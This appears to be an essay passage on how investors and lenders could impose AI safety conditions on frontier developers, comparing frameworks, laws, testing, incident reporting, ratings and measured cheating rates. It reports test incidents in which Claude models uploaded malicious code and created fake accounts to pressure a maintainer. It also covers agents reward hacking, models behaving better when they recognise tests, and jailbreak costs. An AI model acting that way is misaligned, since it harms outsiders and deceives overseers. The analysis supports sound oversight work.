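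Mike Kubzansky, the outgoing head of the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, plans an investor network with its own fund. According to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*, the network would help impact investors, who seek social benefits as well as profit, engage with AI developers and policymakers. The fund would invest in companies in fields such as algorithm auditing and deepfake detection. Such investments are close to Berk and van Binsbergen's advice to pay for useful work directly. More auditors would also make it easier for other financiers to set conditions.

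Omidyar Network, Kubzansky's former employer, joined the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation in investing a combined $5 million in Anthropic about two years earlier. By spring 2026 the stake was worth about $150 million. ImpactAlpha reports that it gave the three investors a better view of the industry, but the article mentions no influence over Anthropic's decisions.

### The demands in *Who Can Say No?*

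Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer investors something more precise than the engagement guides. They want the developers, funders, regulators and deployers of frontier AI to give public answers to three questions:

1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is accountable when it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that choice, and what powers do they have if they object?
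3. What will the organisation do if AI systems develop their successors too quickly for people to review them?

An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has never used or tested such a power can say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a communications department could not write such an answer, which is an advantage over nearly every document described above.

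Large investors would put the questions to the AI developers they hold shares in and to every company in their portfolios that uses the systems. The companies that use the systems matter because a big fund holds shares in most of the world's large companies, so it can't avoid exposure to a fault that affects many deployers at once. How easily anyone could check that investors had done their part varies a great deal.

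| What investors should do | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Put the three questions to developers and deployers | Only if the fund publishes its letters |
| Publish which companies have answered | Yes, by comparing the list with the companies' own statements |
| Vote accordingly | Yes, where funds disclose their votes |
| Engage accordingly | Mostly not, because the meetings are private |
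| Price the risk | No, since a fund that has done so may own the same shares as one that hasn't |
| Later, make outside supervision a condition of money | Yes, if the contract or its main terms are public |

The developers' answers also vary in how easily outsiders can check them and how much they show. An outsider can confirm that a named person exists and whom that person reports to, but not whether the chief executive would accept a refusal. The date is easy to check but shows little. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative figure, but the developer would do the counting and could raise the total by recording trivial challenges. A stop is easier to see when the company announces it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses this autumn, but outsiders still don't learn whether somebody overruled management or management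 wanted to pause anyway.

The second question, whether an outsider can stop a release, is the easiest to check because a contract either grants that power or doesn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that, as far as they can see, no laboratory has yet described anyone outside the company who can stop anything. An investor could ask to see the clause granting that power, and ask who pays the outside supervisor and who can dismiss them.

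For the third question, developers would publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a developer starts preliminary training runs in January and the main run in April, finishes the model at the end of August, and allows six weeks for the check. Building took nearly six times as long as checking if counted from January, but less than four times as long if counted from April. Rosenbacke and colleagues foresee this problem and want the supervisor to time both stages. Until a supervisor exists, the developer times them itself and publishes its definitions, so an investor could compare one developer's figures over time but not easily compare two developers.

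Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they would gain if companies adopted it. They also admit that no theory they cite shows that the measures will work.

The plan's case for investors depends on the claim that developers will answer if funds refuse to hold those that can't. This is doubtful for shares that already trade, because a small boycott barely changes a company's cost of capital. The published list is the stronger part of the plan. Norway's Council on Ethics influenced hundreds of other investors by publishing its reasons. A fund could begin with the handful of frontier developers, long before writing to thousands of deployers.

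## Candidate safety criteria tested on today's developers

A fund that wants to question the few frontier developers still has to decide which answers are good enough. Seven criteria are available now, six for developers and one for deployers.

| Criterion | Can a financier state it in advance? | Who can verify it? | Could an unsafe company pass? | How soon does it go out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
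| Published safety framework | Yes | Anyone can read it, but few can tell whether the company follows it | Yes, with a weak framework | At the next revision, often within a year |
| Compliance with safety laws | Yes | Regulators, mostly in private | Yes, because the laws mainly require disclosure | Slowly, apart from the thresholds |
| Outside testing before release | Yes, if the contract settles access and timing | The tester | Yes, if it releases the model whatever the tester finds | At the next big update |
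| Incident reporting | Yes, with a careful definition | Victims, testers and staff | Yes, if it doesn't look for incidents | Slowly |
| Safety rating | Only by naming the rater | The rater | Yes, if the pass mark is low | In about six months |
| Measured behaviour | Yes, by naming the test and its version | The tester | Yes, if the danger lies elsewhere | Within months |
| Banned uses (deployers) | Yes | Regulators, workers and customers | Yes, by using AI carelessly for something legal | Over years |

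An unsafe company could pass any one of these. Passing several would be harder, because they catch different companies.

### A published safety framework

Anyone can look up whether a developer has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks by June 2026. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai had not published a full one. A fund that required a full framework would therefore keep xAI, although the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its release decisions.

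Developers also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic originally promised to pause training or release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In May 2025, shortly before it released a model that needed stronger protection against theft, it narrowed the set of insiders that the protection had to guard against. Version 3.0 of its framework, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that the world could be less safe if a careful developer stopped while its rivals continued.

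OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any relaxation and to remain more protective than the rival. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

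Some revisions tighten the rules. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Anthropic also did more than its revised framework promised when it delayed its next training run that month without waiting for rivals. The text of a framework is therefore a rough guide to what a developer will do, since the developer may do more or less than it promises.

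A lender can name the dated version in the contract, as in the covenant sketched for chip loans, and require its consent to any weakening. It could be hard to judge whether a revision weakens the document, though. Anthropic's version 3.0 removed the pause, but the Future of Life Institute credits the current framework with commitments to third-party audits. Freezing Google DeepMind's whole document would have kept out the sections it later added on manipulation and on models in internal use. It would be simpler to copy the three or four most important promises into the contract and let the developer revise the rest.

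### Compliance with safety laws

Three sets of legal duties now apply to frontier developers or soon will.

| | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
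| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same large developers, after amendments | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but the duties behind it have applied since August 2025 and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |

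A covenant to "comply with all applicable safety laws" is easy to write but weak, because a developer below the thresholds complies automatically. Outside estimates put DeepSeek's V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, under every threshold in the table. A lender could avoid this problem by requiring the borrower to meet the duties of a large developer under SB 53 whether or not the law covers it. That requirement would also survive the law's repeal, which matters because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

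Even full compliance is a low bar, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it but doesn't specify how safe the result must be. Mistral signed the whole EU code in 2025, but the Future of Life Institute still gave it an F and the lowest score of the nine developers it graded.

It can also be hard to tell whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require for a model with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. If a loan had required OpenAI to follow its framework, the lender would have faced the same dispute with no regulator to settle it.

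Lenders won't see most of the evidence. California keeps incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. The financing contract should therefore require the developer to send the lender's assessor a copy of each incident report when it files the original with the state.

### Outside testing before release

A clause that requires "independent testing before release" omits most of the important terms. The tester needs enough time, a version of the model without its safeguards, and the right to publish its findings.

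Developers have often given less than that. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got an early snapshot of one model on 22 September 2025. The model was probably Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released a week later. Outside evaluators could publish their findings only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them, and the company wrote its own summary of the main points.

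A thorough test doesn't make a release safe. The security company Irregular tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit real, unplanted software flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would have met a covenant that only required outside testing, no matter how alarming the results were. The covenant would also need to require a response to bad results, such as adding a named safeguard before release if the score passes a set level.

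The level would be awkward to choose because the difficulty labels are only rough, with the older model doing slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and because neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Lenders could instead set a minimum for how much it costs to defeat a model's safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers found no universal jailbreak, a method that works across many forbidden requests, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and the estimated cost for the strongest model was more than a hundred times that for the weakest. In July, a $10,000 minimum would have clearly separated the first two models from the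 other two. But attackers get better over time, so a model could fall below the minimum without any change by its developer. The contract should say whether that counts as a breach.

Criteria that apply at "release" are also hard to use, because developers update their models almost weekly (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*) and use powerful models internally before selling them. The research model that led OpenAI to pause training in September was not on sale. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an expiry rule that would help with updates. In its example, an assessment allows for one year of better prompting and tools, and for additional training worth up to 10% of the original compute, which is 10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26. Beyond either limit, the developer has to prepare a new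 assessment. A lender could use the same two limits for retesting, and could require the first test before most of the staff get access.

### Incident reporting

Several events in 2026 are a good test of this criterion, starting with the security evaluations in which Claude models reached real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described the setting as a simulation. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

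SB 53 would probably not have required a report on any of these. Its "critical safety incidents" include the theft of model weights or a loss of control, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, whereas the fake accounts deceived a stranger. The EU code might have applied, since its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, but lawyers could dispute whether these incidents were serious.

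A contract can use a simpler criterion that requires the developer to report any action its model takes on a computer system without the owner's consent, whether in a test or in use. This covers all the Claude cases without requiring proof of harm. It also covers tests that others run, such as the UK institute's, if the developer must report within a few days of hearing from the tester.

The record would work badly as a screen. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary published this autumn, describes Anthropic's plan to let the evaluation organisation METR review its incidents from inside the company, and notes that OpenAI has a similar arrangement.

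A fund that excluded every developer with more than three reported incidents would drop Anthropic and keep DeepSeek, which has no visible channel for staff to report incidents. The speed and completeness of reports are better criteria than their number. Meta and Google also confirmed this year that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, so a developer with a clean record may have checked less.

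### Safety ratings

A rating lets a financier rely on someone else's judgement. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts grade each company on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averages their grades. These are the results for July 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
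| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

A fund with a pass mark of C would keep three companies. With a pass mark of C+, it would have kept OpenAI in December 2025 and sold it in July, when its grade fell one step. If the fund instead used the grade for existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling much more powerful systems, a pass mark of C would exclude all nine.

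The index would work much better as a screen than as a covenant. The experts choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a borrower could fairly object to a default that depended on them. The evidence also goes out of date, and the July edition stopped collecting it on 3 June, before the summer's security incidents came to light.

Financiers should also check whether a rater has ties to the companies it rates. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. There is no sign that this affected the grades, which outside experts assigned, but a lender would normally want an assessor without such a tie.

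### Measured behaviour and a 5% cut-off

In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests of how AI models behave. One test measures how often an AI agent engages in "reward hacking", meaning that it cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

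Suppose a fund excluded any model that cheats in more than 5% of runs.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | At a 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Pass |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Pass |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Pass |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Fail |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | Fail |
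| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | Fail |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | Fail |

The cut-off separates these developers clearly only at 5%. At 4%, Anthropic would fail. At 10%, Gemini 4 Neon would pass and Gemini 4 Hydrogen would fail, although Gray Swan published its reports on them six days apart. The fund would then have to decide whether to judge Google by its newest model, its worst one or an average, since it can't buy shares in Gemini 4 Neon alone. Ball proposes regulating the company, including its research and internal processes, because models change too fast to be a stable unit to regulate. A fund that followed this approach could require every model on sale to pass, which would push Google to withdraw or repair Gemini 3.8 Flash.

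Anthropic's pass is also less secure than it looks. The uncertainty in a measured rate is roughly

*SE* = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the rate, *n* the number of runs and *SE* the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. With a rate of 4.1% and, say, 500 runs, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. A model whose true rate was 4.1% would then score above 5% about one time in six. Runs of the same scenario tend to go the same way, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. A fund could reduce the problem by excluding a model only after two failures in a row.

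The choice of test matters even more. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a rival test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 39%, Gemini with 75% and Grok with 78%. With a 5% cut-off, Opus 5.5 therefore passes the other test but fails CheatBench, as do the other companies' models.

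The UK AI Security Institute measured cheating a third way, in security tests whose rules forbid certain shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and between 11.4% and 14.1% for three OpenAI models, over 475 runs each. The Institute regards these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating. Cheating was common in many models across all the tests, but a contract requiring a rate "under 5%" would be meaningless unless it named the test.

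A low rate on one behaviour is also weak evidence about others. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and Anthropic's models were close behind. A fund that ranked developers on that test would put Google first.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, as Anthropic warns on its alignment research blog. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this means a lender has to trust Gray Swan. Its co-founder Zico Kolter has chaired OpenAI's safety and security committee, and OpenAI's models hold the top places. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

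A cut-off also needs tightening as models improve. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target cheating rate is "very close to 0%", because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. If most new models fall below 5% next year, the fund's rule will exclude mainly old ones.

### Banned uses for deployers

Deployers seldom train models, so most of these criteria don't fit them. A financier can instead list the uses it won't fund, and Article 5 of the EU AI Act is a ready-made list. It has applied since February 2025 and bans eight practices:

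- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting their age, disability or poverty to do so
- scoring people on their social behaviour, where this leads to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping
- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
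- inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

Uses like these are easier to list than capabilities because each one combines an action with a setting that an outsider can recognise. In the Commission's guidelines, for example, call-centre software that detects anger in employees' voices falls under the ban on reading emotions at work, but software that detects it in customers' voices does not. A lender could check which kind a call centre uses by reading the purchase contract and talking to the staff, without testing the model. The answer would also stay the same if the call centre switched to a better model, whereas checking a model against a list of dangerous capabilities would require new tests after every update.

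The vaguer entries are harder to apply. Establishing "significant harm" from manipulation requires an investigation, as does the human rights criterion that Norway's fund applied to Cognyte. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a financier that wanted to cover those systems would have to write its own entries and would have the same difficulty as Norway in defining autonomous weapons.

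Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list in Article 5 needs changing, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve any amendment. New uses appear in the meantime. In early 2026, after people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent, both the Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new ban on such systems. A financier can also review its list every year and change it faster, either by writing loan contracts that let the list change annually with the borrower's agreement or by updating its own policy for new loans.

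A deployer that avoids all eight practices can still do a lot of damage, for example by letting an unreliable model decide which patients see a doctor first. Ball doesn't oppose rules about uses, but argues that they can easily become onerous and that even good ones are insufficient. The Claude incidents support the second point. Nobody was using the models to attack outsiders, so a list of banned uses would not have covered them.

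### Principles, rules and paperwork

Several of these criteria go out of date quickly because they specify a number, a test or a version. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for regulators. It contrasts principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with rules, such as a requirement to follow a particular testing protocol. Rules provide more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles under close supervision and adding rules as knowledge improves.

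Their advice depends on stated assumptions, two of which fit financiers poorly. The first is that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate, even if they can't write detailed rules. Most banks can't do either. The second is that developers can cope with uncertainty about what a regulator wants. A borrower will accept much less uncertainty in a contract that lets the lender demand $35 billion back. Financiers therefore need more rules than regulators do, at least for anything that triggers a penalty. Deadlines for reporting incidents and terms of access for testers can be rules now, while the adequacy of safeguards probably has to remain a matter of judgement.

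A safety case is one way to organise that judgement. Buhl and colleagues describe four parts: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for the arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Unlike a covenant to keep a framework, a safety case requires the developer to explain why following the framework would make the system safe enough. Because the developer chooses the methods, the contract doesn't have to specify a test that will be obsolete in a year.

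The objective can still be unrealistic. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a less than one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test of a model a few months old could come close to demonstrating that directly, so any claim to meet the objective would depend almost entirely on arguments.

The main objection to process criteria is that they reward paperwork. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. They think current proposals for AI are at risk of this, because the case for safety rests mostly on the developer having found nothing wrong with the finished system. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout the design, and test flights are only part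 of the evidence.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, a year after its safety case was completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers behind the fire.

Safety cases may still be worth requiring. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners consider them effective. The objection is about who reads them. A bank that files the document unread will get safety only on paper. The developer has a reason to find its own mistakes first if an expert reviewer reruns some of the tests and can stop the next payout by refusing to approve the safety case.

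One possible source of such reviewers is Ball's proposal for private bodies, authorised by the government, that would certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Lenders might welcome both the certification and the protection, since the protection would make borrowers more likely to be able to repay. But it would also remove some of the borrowers' reason to be careful. Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient certifier, though Ball's plan includes safeguards against this. A lender could add its own safeguard by accepting certificates only from bodies that have turned a developer down, although a new body would need time to build that record.
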